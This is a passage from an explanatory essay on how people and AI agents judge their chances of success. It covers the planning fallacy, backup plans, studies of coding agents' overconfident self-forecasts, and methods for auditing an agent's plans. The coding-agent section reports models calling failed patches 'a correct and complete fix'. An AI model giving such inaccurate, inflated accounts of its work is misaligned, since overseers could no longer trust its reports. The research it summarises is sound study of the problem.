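Certainty about a choice causes more trouble for a program that has to calculate the value of every option, including those it will not take. Suppose such a program is choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, and knows its own code so well that it is sure it will take the ten. To value the five, it might calculate how much money it gets given that it takes the five. *Embedded Agency* points out that this calculation is undefined, because it requires dividing by the probability that the program takes the five, which is zero.

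A program that searches for proofs can do worse, because Löb's theorem can lead it to prove that taking the ten would get it nothing, and so to take the five. *Embedded Agency* calls this misleading statement a *spurious counterfactual*. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the program never observes the payoff from taking the ten.

One possible fix is to have the program search for any proof about what each bill is worth, starting with the shortest. This works in the simplest version of the problem, because the program can easily prove that taking the ten gets it ten. But if the environment is harder to predict, the correct proof becomes longer while the misleading one stays short, so the program finds the misleading one first.

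If the program is uncertain about what it will do, the division is possible, but the answer may still be wrong. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would also do many other things badly, so the agent expects a bad outcome from going right and keeps going left. The courier would make the same mistake if she had only ever taken the bridge when she had a fever, and blamed the bridge for her bad driving.

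A more promising repair is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action at least occasionally. It can then learn what the ten is worth, but only if it meets many similar choices and can survive its mistakes. This would not suit a choice that comes only once, or a robot deciding whether to step off a roof. A designer could instead follow Levi and forbid the program to predict its present choice, but would then have to stop a program that can read its own code from drawing valid conclusions from that code.

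### Beliefs that make themselves true

Doubt about success can also prevent its own correction. Suppose a student will sit an exam only if her credence that she will pass is at least 0.5. Her chance of passing is 0.8 if she sits it and 0 if she doesn't.

| Her credence that she will pass | Does she sit the exam? | Her actual chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 |
| 0.3 | No | 0 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.8 |
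| 0.8 | Yes | 0.8 |

Only 0 and 0.8 match the chances they produce. Mathematicians call values like these *fixed points*. *On decision-prediction fixed points* describes the same pattern in self-confidence. People's beliefs that they are competent or incompetent are both, in a way, true and rational, because people who think they are competent work at improving and become more competent, while people who think they are incompetent may stop trying.

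Each credence is accurate if the student holds it, so she cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. Giving up even scores better under one common way of scoring forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the credence and the result, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The confident student scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 on average. The pessimist gets a perfect score of 0, because she stays at home and is certain not to pass.

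The student could consider only the accurate beliefs and choose the one with the best results for her. If passing is worth 10 to her and the effort of sitting the exam is worth −3, confidence brings her 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 on average and pessimism brings her 0, so she would choose confidence. This method is similar to Velleman's idea that people can make a belief true by accepting it, but it does not permit wishful thinking. She could not choose to be certain that she will pass, because her chance would still be only 0.8.

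*Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* denies that beliefs about one's own actions are special. "I will go to the beach this evening" is true if the speaker goes, just as a forecast of rain is true if it rains. A tsunami, a cold or a change of mood could make it false. The belief seems circular only if it comes before the decision, but normally a person believes he will go because he has decided to.

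This is right about the beach, but the student's credence does come before her decision, because she uses it to decide. She should decide instead by asking how likely she is to pass *if she sits the exam*. The answer is 0.8 whether she is confident or not, so she should sit it.

But she may have trouble finding that answer. If she is certain that she won't sit the exam, she can't calculate it by conditioning, for the same reason the program couldn't put a value on the five-dollar bill. She can't learn it from her own exams either, because she never takes any. She needs other evidence, such as the results of similar students or a practice paper.

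The question also has no single answer if confidence affects performance. In a 2013 example from Hilary Greaves, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of getting across equals his credence that he will. If he jumps, every credence from 0 to 1 is therefore accurate. If he has to jump and can choose what to believe, he should be certain of success.

Confidence rarely affects the outcome so much. Suppose instead that Bob's chance of success would be 0.5 if he were sure he would fall and 0.7 if he were sure he would succeed. With a credence of *c*, his chance would be 0.5 + 0.2*c*. This equals *c* only when *c* is 0.625, so only that credence would be accurate, and Bob should use it to decide whether to jump.

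## What people and AI agents expect when they plan

Bob needs a fair idea of his own chances to decide whether to jump. Psychologists have tested how well people judge their chances, often by asking when they will finish something, and AI researchers have more recently asked language models similar questions. Some of these studies measure what an agent forecasts, others what it assumes while planning, and others what it does. These can differ, as when the courier insures a room she fully expects to use.

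### How long people think a task will take

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to feel sure that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) first looked for it among 37 students finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, then estimated it again assuming everything went as well as possible, and again assuming everything went as badly as possible.

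| Estimate | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 49% |

The 33 students who submitted before the study ended took 55.5 days on average. Fewer than half of the whole group finished even by their worst-case date. Their estimates were still informative, because students who predicted later dates tended to finish later.

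In a second study, researchers asked for probabilities too. Each of 104 students named a piece of academic work and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. On average they were 74 per cent certain of finishing the academic work by the time they predicted, but 37 per cent did. For the other tasks they were 70 per cent certain, and about 42 per cent finished in time. Telling some students that the researchers would check their predictions made no difference, so the students were probably not just trying to look efficient.

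People can finish later than they predicted and still achieve their goal. Among the students whose academic work had a deadline, 81 per cent met the deadline, but only 39 per cent finished by the time they had predicted. A friend making plans around an essay could usually have relied on its deadline, but would usually have been disappointed if they had relied on the date the writer expected to finish.

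Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71 per cent of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go, 3 per cent were about problems they might face, and 1 per cent were about past problems. The students were 84 per cent certain of their predictions, but 44 per cent of them finished by the time they had predicted.

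This is close to direct evidence that people plan as if they will succeed, since they described a series of steps and hardly mentioned that any might fail. But someone asked when she will finish an essay will naturally go through her week, and she may leave out an obstacle without believing it won't arise. Students who mentioned the past were no more likely to finish on time, but too few mentioned it for the comparison to be informative.

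Remembering earlier delays is not enough to correct the forecast. In another experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. They recalled usually finishing such work about a day before it was due. One group only predicted when they would finish. Another group first recalled their past assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen.

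| Group | Average underestimate | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted straight away | 1.3 days | 29% |
| Recalled the past first | 1.0 day | 38% |
| Connected the past to this task | 0.1 days | 60% |

The third group's predictions were less biased but no more accurate. Predictions in every group were off by about two days on average, but the third group's errors went in both directions. These students made more cautious forecasts, but they didn't seem to plan differently. Only one in eight listed any past experience among their thoughts, and they mentioned possible obstacles about as rarely as everyone else, so as far as the researchers could tell, their plans still left out failure.

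People seem to discount other people's optimism better than their own. Students blamed temporary circumstances more for their own late work than for a friend's. Observers predicting how long someone else would take made more use of that person's record, but they overestimated the time. An outsider's forecast may therefore need to be shortened.

*Backward planning* cites later studies that found the same underestimation in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks, so the basic finding does not depend on these few groups of Canadian students.

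### Choosing a goal and planning how to reach it

Gollwitzer and Keller (2016) hold in *Mindset Theory* that people who are still deciding whether to pursue a goal weigh the pros and cons evenly and judge their chances of success realistically. Once they have decided and begin to plan when, where and how to act, they become more optimistic and give more weight to the pros. Gollwitzer calls these the *deliberative* and *implemental* mindsets. If this is right, people might do better to judge their chances before they start planning.

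Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, tested this on 81 students. Some wrote about an unresolved problem, such as whether to end a relationship, and listed the likely consequences of acting and of doing nothing. Others chose a project they had already decided on and wrote five steps toward it, with a time, place and method for each. All then rated how likely they and the average student were to suffer each of five misfortunes, including divorce, a car accident and a mugging.

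The planners rated their own risk about 1.9 points below the average student's on a seven-point scale. The deliberators rated theirs 1.2 points below, as did a separate group who had done neither exercise. So planning made people more optimistic about their risk than they normally were, while deliberating did not make them more realistic. A second study, with 70 students and another comparison group, found the same pattern, and the effect of planning was largest for risks that people think they can control.

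The comparison groups are an imperfect baseline because they filled in their questionnaires in a classroom and skipped the exercise, which took at least half an hour. The two exercises also gave people different things to think about. An unresolved problem is likely to be gloomier than a project someone is determined to carry out, and the deliberators ended up in a much worse mood. But Taylor and Gollwitzer found that mood mostly did not explain the difference in perceived risk.

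The bigger problem is that a person's estimate of her risk of being mugged is not a forecast of whether her plan will work. Researchers can measure the mindsets this way because, according to Keller and Gollwitzer (2017), they carry over to tasks unrelated to the one that produced them. But someone could become more optimistic in general without becoming more optimistic about her own project. *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction* reports evidence closer to such a forecast. In a study of 151 people, those in an implemental mindset predicted that they would complete their personal goals sooner than those in a deliberative mindset did. In a second study, with 78 people, the effect appeared only when motivation to finish the task was low.

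This gives the courier a modest reason to estimate her chance of reaching the town first, and only then plan her evening there. It doesn't show that planning makes people believe outright that they will succeed, though some philosophers think intending does.

None of these experiments tested whether people come to believe a premise because their plan needs it. An informal exercise suggests that they might. An instructor asked three junior AI safety researchers to write out a complete solution to a level of a puzzle game, with a probability for each step, before making any move. Each decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful guess about the rules was true, and then gave that guess a probability of around 70 per cent. When the guess failed, they did the same with another, and all nine guesses were wrong.

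They had some excuse, because a puzzle has a solution, so if only one guess allows a solution, that guess must be right. But they wrongly thought they had ruled out every other guess. A planner whose problem might have no solution would not have this excuse. Still, this is an anecdote about three people and one kind of puzzle, and a later group with more experienced members seems to have done better.

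### Whether a backup plan reduces effort

Planning for failure might correct some of this optimism, but it could also make failure more likely. Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, asked people to unscramble sentences and promised a small reward for doing well. Before starting, some participants had to think of what they could do if they missed the reward. For example, those working for a free snack thought of other ways to get free food on campus.

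| Reward | Participants | Sentences solved with a backup plan | Sentences solved without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack | 160 | 4.21 | 4.48 |
| Leaving five minutes early | 119 | 6.67 | 7.23 |
| Leaving five minutes early | 368 | 6.80 | 7.14 |
| One dollar | 134 | 2.38 | 3.32 |

The second and third experiments each included another group, who either read about easy ways to save five minutes or listed what they would do with the time. These people did about as well as those who had no extra exercise, so neither a less valuable reward nor tiredness seems to explain the result. In the last experiment, people with a backup plan said they wanted the dollar less, and this accounted for part of the difference in scores.

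The backup plans changed people's behaviour in the experiments, but they do not seem to have done so by making people expect to fail. In a pretest with 121 people, those who had made a backup plan rated their chance of earning the reward at 4.01 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.68 for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is weaker than four positive results suggest, because most of the differences were only just statistically significant, the rewards were tiny, and direct replications are hard to find. *First Evidence for "The Backup Plan Paradox"*, by Napolitano and Freund, reports five studies of a similar question, most of them correlational. Their experiment with 204 people in a simulated negotiation found that simply having a backup plan did no harm. People did worse if they thought their backup plan was very useful, because they were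 then more likely to abandon their first plan for it.

Even if backup plans reduce effort, working less may be sensible. In *Do Resit Exams Promote Lower Investments of Study Time?* (2016), Nijenkamp, Nieuwenstein and colleagues gave 50 students an imaginary exam to prepare for. Each unit of study cost 1 cent, a pass earned 10 cents, and a graph showed how likely they were to pass after any amount of study. The researchers calculated that the best investment was 7 units if there was only one exam, but 5.5 if anyone who failed could take it again. A student who can resit loses less by failing, so the last units of study are no longer worth their cost.

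Across two experiments, people studied less when they could resit. The effect was stronger among those who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning and weaker when the second chance was uncertain. *Controlling the Resit Effect by Means of Investment Depreciation* treats a resit as a simple kind of backup plan and offers this as an alternative to Shin and Milkman's account, in which people with a backup plan want the goal less. Real students may also study less when they can resit. Nijenkamp and colleagues cite a study of a psychology course in which students with one attempt at each test averaged 33.6 out of 45, while those who could keep the best of three attempts averaged 31.3 on their first.

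This effect would make the refundable room more expensive for the courier. The refund was worth its surcharge of 5 because it saved her an expected loss of 8. But if it also made her hurry less, and cut her chance of delivering on time from 0.9 to 0.86, she would lose another 4 on a delivery worth 100. The refund would then cost her 9 in total, more than it saved. Paul's aspiring judge would have the same problem if preparing for another career made her study less. But Shin and Milkman expect the effect only where success depends on effort, so the refund wouldn't lower the chances of a courier who was already driving as fast as she safely could.

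### What coding agents forecast

A language model can act as a coding agent by reading files, running commands and editing a program until it has fixed a fault or added a feature. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three such agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that usually require changes to several files. A second copy of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success before the work started, at three points along the way, and after seeing the finished change, or *patch*. A patch counted as successful if it passed automatic tests.

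| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Forecast three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Forecast after checking the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |

Every model's average forecast was at least 34 points too high, both before and after the work. The gap is similar to the one between the students' 74 per cent certainty and their 37 per cent success, but the students had chosen their own tasks and dates, so the similarity doesn't show that people and models are equally bad at forecasting their own success. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.33 before starting and 0.40 afterwards on the squared-difference measure from the exam example, where lower is better. Someone who knew only its overall success rate, and gave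 every task a 35 per cent chance, would have scored 0.23.

A forecaster that is always too optimistic can still be useful if it gives higher chances to the tasks that succeed. One test is how often a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, which would happen half the time by guessing. For forecasts made before starting, it happened 62 per cent of the time with GPT-5.2-Codex, 53 per cent with Gemini and 64 per cent with Claude. For forecasts made after seeing the patch, the figures were 58, 51 and 55 per cent. With only 100 tasks, the drop could be chance, but it is surprising that seeing the patch did not help.

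Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from how hard the task was. In one case, the model estimated a 45 per cent chance of success before the agent started, because the agent would need the exact name of a browser setting and had nowhere to look it up. After seeing a tidy patch, the model raised its estimate to 82 per cent, but the patch failed. In another case, the model called a patch "a correct and complete fix" and gave it a 92 per cent chance, but it also failed. These false reports of success look like honest mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues did not test whether agents knowingly report unfinished work as finished.

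Forecasts made during the work are harder to interpret. In this study, they usually fell as the agent worked, by about the same amount whether it went on to succeed or fail. A user who stopped the agent whenever its forecast dropped would have stopped many attempts that would have succeeded.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in some models. They tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 499 software tasks and asked for a new forecast after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The wording may explain some of the difference between the two studies, since Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the working model how likely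 it was to succeed.

### Newer models and experience of failure

Barkan and colleagues also asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming problems. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning because a model that could reason first might solve the problem before forecasting. Every model was overconfident. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker Claude models to the stronger ones, but the GPT and Llama families did not show this trend. On the longer tasks, models trained to reason before answering forecast no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

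All the models in both studies date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may do better. But a smaller gap between predicted and actual success would not by itself show that a model had become better at assessing its own abilities. If a model gives every task a 90 per cent chance of success, its overestimate falls from 55 points to 5 when its success rate rises from 35 to 85 per cent. The gap shrinks because the model has become better at programming, but its estimates still don't indicate which tasks it will fail.

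To test whether models act on their forecasts, Barkan and colleagues offered them nine contracts in sequence. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if it solved the problem and lost a dollar if it didn't. The researchers chose problems so that the model could solve about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. With perfect forecasts, a model could earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Each model could see the results of its earlier contracts.

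GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or choices and kept earning about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down roughly half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It could already tell easy problems from hard ones to some extent, and it did not get better at this. The ability had been no use while it accepted nearly every contract.

Sonnet 3.5's average forecast also stayed well above one half, even though it was now declining half of the work. It behaved cautiously while its forecasts remained too high, whereas the students who connected their past to their present assignment had made cautious forecasts without visibly changing their plans. Barkan and colleagues attribute Sonnet 3.5's behavior to risk aversion. They find that all the models chose roughly as a rational agent would if their stated chances of success were correct, which suggests that the models' poor decisions came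 mainly from poor estimates.

Neither study gave the programming tasks to human forecasters, so people might not have done better. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Trent Cash and others, who asked people and language models to predict how well they would answer trivia questions and interpret hand-drawn pictures. The models' predictions were usually at least as accurate as the people's.

### Asking for reasons to expect failure

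Kaddour and colleagues tried to reduce the overconfidence by telling each model to look for bugs in a finished patch and then estimate the chance that it worked, instead of asking whether the patch was correct. The average forecast fell by 13 to 15 points for each model, to 61 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, 62 per cent for Gemini and 47 per cent for Claude. All three were still at least 20 points too high. The share of failed patches that received a forecast of 70 per cent or more fell from 72 to 45 per cent.

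In the best cases, the model found a real fault. One failed patch had added a single line to make a library catalogue retrieve an extra identifier for each book. A model checking the patch gave it an 85 per cent chance of being correct. When told to find problems, the model found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25 per cent chance.

Searching for bugs lowered the forecasts but did not always make them better informed. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed, so the search did not help it tell them apart. A simple statistical correction of its original forecasts would have removed more of the bias. Gemini lowered its forecasts by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude by 16 and 8, which suggests that the search gave them some useful information.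 But there were so few successes that these differences could also be due to chance. The search also more than doubled the cost of each check, from 23 to 52 cents.

Asking several models is not a reliable alternative, because the three models were usually wrong even when they agreed. On 87 per cent of the tasks, they agreed before any work started about whether the agent would succeed, but they were right in only 13 per cent of those cases. When they looked for bugs in the finished patches, they agreed on 44 per cent of the tasks and were right in 38 per cent of those.

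## What an audit of a plan can show

Agents often overestimate their own chances of success, so someone who depends on an agent's plan may want to check it. In a *plan audit*, someone other than the agent examines the plan to find out what it assumes, what it commits the agent to and how likely it is to work.

Suppose an auditor reads the courier's plan to take the main road, deliver the parcel by six and sleep at the hotel. The plan has no fallback, but that doesn't show that she is sure she will arrive. Her credence is only 0.9, and she turned down the refundable room because the surcharge of 15 was more than her expected loss of 8. She might also lack a fallback because she means to replan if something goes wrong. Or she may have one that she didn't write down, such as a friend who would buy the room from her.

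### Why a fallback is missing

The auditor can test these explanations by making failure more expensive while keeping the odds the same. Suppose the hotel has only a suite left, at 400, and still charges 15 to make it refundable. If the courier's credence that she will arrive is 0.9, she now expects to lose 40 on a non-refundable booking, so she should pay the surcharge. If she were certain of arriving, she would expect to lose nothing and would never pay it.

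The price at which she starts to pay is also informative. By the rule for fallbacks, she should switch when her expected loss equals the surcharge, so

1 − *p* = 15 / (the room price at which she switches).

If she switches at 150, her credence is about 0.9. If she switches at 300, it is about 0.95.

A second test is to ask her to act out what she would do if the road were shut. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

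| Why she has no fallback | The room costs 400 | She acts out a closed road |
|---|---|---|
| She is certain she will arrive | She books without a refund | She has to improvise |
| The refund was not worth its cost | She pays for the refund | She accepts the loss |
| She means to replan | She pays only if she could not recover the money later | She looks for a new plan |
| She left the fallback out of the written plan | She relies on it if it still covers the loss | She describes it at once |

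The first test works only if nothing but the cost changes. With 400 at stake, she might leave earlier and improve her odds. She might also pay for the refund because she dislikes large losses, even if she thinks failure is very unlikely. To allow for this, the auditor could offer her insurance at the same price against an equal loss with known odds, such as one she suffers if she draws the only black ball from a bag of ten. If she switches at the same price in both cases, she is treating failure as a one-in-ten risk.

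Even then, the test measures her credence, not whether she believes outright that she will arrive. Ross and Schroeder discuss a view on which raising the stakes could itself end that belief. An agent that never buys a fallback, whatever the price, also isn't necessarily certain of success. FF-Replan would never buy the refund, because its plans leave out the possibility of failure.

### The steps of an audit

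A longer plan needs a more systematic check. The auditor can work through six steps:

1. List what must hold before each step and what will hold after it.
2. Mark the preconditions that the agent only assumes.
3. Find the later commitments that depend on them.
4. Ask what else must happen for all the agent's intentions to succeed together.
5. Estimate the chance that the whole plan works.
6. Find the steps that the agent cannot undo.

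Suppose the courier has won a contract that starts on Monday and requires a larger van. She has 2,000 in savings. She plans to sell her old van for 6,000 and buy a larger one at auction for up to 9,000.

| Step | What must hold before it | What holds after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sell the old van on Friday | The dealer still wants it | The dealer owes her 6,000 and she has no van |
| 2. Receive the money | The payment clears by Saturday | She has 8,000 |
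| 3. Take the train to the auction | The train is running and she has her ticket | She is at the auction |
| 4. Buy a larger van | A suitable one sells for 9,000 or less, and she can pay | She owns a larger van |
| 5. Drive it home on Sunday | The van is roadworthy and insured | She is ready for Monday |

She has checked the train timetable, but she only assumes that the dealer still wants her van and that the auction will have a suitable one. Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, quotes a similar distinction from US military doctrine, in which a fact is information known to be true and an assumption is a supposition. Her expectation of having 8,000 differs from both because it depends on her own sale. Thomason's check for whether an expected result depends on one's own actions is also useful here, because if she drops the sale, she has to drop every expectation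 that depends on it.

A plan is more vulnerable if many steps need a fact that it establishes only once, so such preconditions deserve more attention. In *Anticipatory Thinking*, Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer count how many steps need each fact and how often the plan establishes it. The courier, for example, charges her phone once, on Friday morning, then needs it to confirm the payment, show her train ticket and bid at the auction. The table includes none of this, so the auditor would find it only by asking how she will carry out each step.

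In Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer's example, a simulated agent crosses a grid in eight moves. Every move requires that the agent be able to move, a condition the plan establishes only at the start. Their method searches for events that could make this condition false, and finds that a gust of wind could blow the agent into a sandpit after any of the first four moves. Digging out would take three actions. A grappling hook would reduce that to one, but buying and packing the hook takes two more, so it saves actions only if the agent expects to fall in more than once on average. The search can find only events already in the agent's model.

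Next, the auditor looks for commitments outside the plan. The courier has hired a helper to start on Monday and given up her small garage, both on the assumption that she will have the larger van. If she doesn't get it, she will still owe the helper's wages. The plan lists only the price of the van, so it understates what she would lose.

The fourth step reveals a gap in the money. Each purchase and sale looks possible, but she will have only 8,000 and the van may cost 9,000. At that price, the plan needs another 1,000, perhaps from the money she has set aside for tax. The household robot had a similar gap between its two purchases, which only a bank robbery could fill. The auditor should therefore ask her where the money will come from, since she may not be willing to use every possible source.

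### The chance of the whole plan

Suppose each of the five steps has a 0.95 chance of working. If the steps are independent, the chance that they all work is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Suppose she adds a fallback at one step that works 80 per cent of the time when the step fails. That step's chance of success rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and the whole plan's to 0.95⁴ × 0.99, or about 0.81. With a fallback this good at every step, the plan's chance of success would be about 0.95.

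If the auditor asks how likely each step is to work given that the earlier ones have worked, multiplying the answers gives the chance that the whole plan works, even if the steps affect one another. If the auditor has only a separate figure of 0.95 for each step, the chance of the whole could be anywhere from 0.75, if no two steps ever fail together, to 0.95, if they always do. With a shared cause of failure, such as a flat phone, the plan's chance of success may therefore be higher than 0.77. But a shared cause also makes some fallbacks less useful. If she misses the auction because her phone is flat, she can't use it to find another van online.

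The chance of success does not show how bad a failure would be. If the dealer turns down her old van, she still has it and has lost little. Once she has sold it, a failure at step 2, 3 or 4 leaves her with no van. The table compares two fallbacks that each work 80 per cent of the time.

| Fallback | Chance that she is ready on Monday | Chance that she has sold one van and not bought another |
|---|---|---|
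| None | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| A second dealer who may buy the old van | 0.81 | 0.141 |
| A second seller who may have a larger van | 0.81 | 0.101 |

Both fallbacks raise her chance of success equally, but the second dealer slightly increases the risk of leaving her without a van, because it makes her more likely to get past the point of no return. She could remove that risk by borrowing money for the weekend and selling the old van last, though she might then end up in debt with two vans. An auditor who calculated only the chance of success would miss these differences.

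A designer can also build such checks into the agent. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, proposes treating an adopted plan as a contract with preconditions, postconditions and *invariants*, which must stay true throughout. In one example, a program managing a fleet of electric vehicles receives a warning that a battery is overheating. It simulates what might happen and can then reduce the vehicle's power, which is easy to reverse. If any check fails, it takes no action and refers the case to a person. The program logs each step, so an auditor can replay the episode instead of relying on the written plan.

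### Finding assumptions that nobody listed

The hardest assumptions to find are those that the planner has stopped noticing. RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for finding such assumptions. Its *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) observes that unwelcome surprises in organisations often come from an assumption their leaders had forgotten they were making.

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar divides the audit into five steps. Planners list their assumptions, then look for those that are both *load-bearing* (the plan depends on them) and vulnerable to some plausible event. They then choose *signposts* to warn them that an assumption is failing, *shaping actions* to help keep it true, and *hedging actions* to prepare in case it fails. The courier could use the auction's catalogue as a signpost. As a shaping action, she could ask the seller of a suitable van to accept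 an early offer, and as a hedging action, she could reserve a hire van for Monday.

Dewar explains that the method does not depend on how likely the plan is to succeed. This makes it useful when nobody can give sensible odds, but the courier would still need some idea of the odds to decide whether the hire van was worth its price.

The *premortem* is a simpler exercise in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and then explain why. This could help people like the students who hardly mentioned possible problems. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised it, tested it with two colleagues in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010). According to *The premortem*, which summarises the experiment, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Confidence fell about twice as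 much among students who imagined that the plan had failed as among those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. It rose again when students came up with solutions, most of all in the premortem group.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and it doesn't show that they would make better plans. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced participants' confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but they were no more likely to act to improve their results.

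It also led them to blame imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. A courier doing a premortem might therefore list a cancelled train and overlook the chance that she will change her mind at the auction and keep her money. An auditor can correct for this by asking separately how the courier's own delay, distraction or second thoughts could make the plan fail.

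### What an agent's choices reveal about its odds

An auditor can learn more by setting an agent many different goals and watching what it does. Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at enough multi-stage goals, its choices contain an approximate model of its environment. They also give a procedure for extracting that model without looking inside the agent.

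Suppose an auditor wants to find the chance that the courier reaches the town on time by the main road. The courier will drive it 100 times, always as fast as she can. The auditor tells her that she will succeed if she puts on a red cap before the first trip and is then on time *at most k* times, or if she puts on a blue cap instead and is then on time *more than k* times.

If *k* is 50, the courier should choose the blue cap, because she will almost certainly be on time more than 50 times. As the auditor raises *k*, the red cap becomes the better choice. If her true chance of being on time is 0.9 and she always chooses the more probable option, she switches when *k* reaches 90. The auditor only needs to see which cap she puts on to find this value. The procedure then subtracts a half from it and divides by the number of trips, which gives an estimate of 0.895.

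The theorem limits how wrong the estimate can be. Let *p* be the true chance, *n* the largest number of successive subgoals that the agent can handle, and *δ* its greatest shortfall, so that its chance of reaching any such goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. Then

error ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

Choosing a cap counts as one subgoal and each trip as two, so 100 trips make 201 subgoals. If the courier always chooses optimally, the error is at most 0.03. With only ten trips, it could be as large as 0.095. Even if the courier were only guaranteed half the best possible chance of success over the 100 trips, the error would be at most about 0.042.

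The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the odds of moving between them never change, and that the agent can see the current state completely. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can get from any state to any other. Because this last assumption rules out irreversible steps, the theorem doesn't cover the man on the roof who may break his neck. Such steps are among those an auditor most needs to understand.

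The probability of a rare danger is also hard to estimate from an agent's choices. If the road had a 0.001 chance of closing on any trip, the error in the estimate after 100 trips could be about 0.003, three times the probability itself. If an agent pursues only goals that it must reach with its next action, its choices may reveal nothing about the odds, because it might know which action is best without knowing how likely that action is to work.

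Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then used each agent's choices to estimate the odds. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence.

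This is encouraging, but the agents in the experiment planned with explicit learned models. The experiment tested whether an auditor could recover the odds from those agents' choices, but not whether this would be as easy with agents trained in other ways.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that sometimes choose at random. For an agent that randomises, the auditor must find out which cap it chooses more than half the time, and the guarantee holds only if *δ* is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem stated, although Richens and colleagues had already noted that their proof used only a small set of goals.

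Both theorems let an auditor recover the true odds because they assume the agent is good at reaching its goals. If the courier wrongly thought the main road usually made her late, she would choose the wrong caps and fail the test of competence. Richens and colleagues show that the auditor can recover her mistaken odds by assuming instead that she does nearly as well as possible *according to her own model*, but the auditor would have to justify that assumption. The theorem also does not show that an agent uses the recovered odds to plan, or that it believes any particular plan will succeed.

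### Measuring what an agent is trying to do

An auditor may know the odds and want to find out what the agent was aiming at. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, compares what an agent did with the best and worst it could have done. *P*max is the highest chance of reaching some outcome that any allowed way of acting would give, *P*min is the lowest, and *P*agent is the chance given how this agent actually acts. Then

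agency = *P*max − *P*min

intention quotient = (*P*agent − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).

*Agency* measures how much the agent's choices matter to the outcome. The *intention quotient* measures how much of that influence the agent uses to bring the outcome about. If the courier could stay at home, with no chance of delivering, or take the main road, with a 0.9 chance, her agency is 0.9. Her intention quotient is 1 if she takes the main road and about 0.67 if she takes the bridge.

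She can have a high quotient without expecting to succeed. If the road had only a 0.2 chance and the bridge 0.1, she would still have a quotient of 1 for taking the road. She could also be fully committed with a quotient of 0.67, if she took the bridge because she thought it was faster.

Cano Córdoba applies the measures to a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian. A parked truck blocks the view, and a puddle makes the road slippery. In the original accident, the quotient is 0.73 but the agency is only 0.18, so the driver's choices have too little influence to show much about its aim. Cano Córdoba then varies the puddle, the view and the pedestrian's caution, calculates what the driver would have done in each case, and averages the quotients, giving more weight to cases with higher agency.

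If the average agency is at least 0.5, the method counts an average quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The table compares three driving programs.

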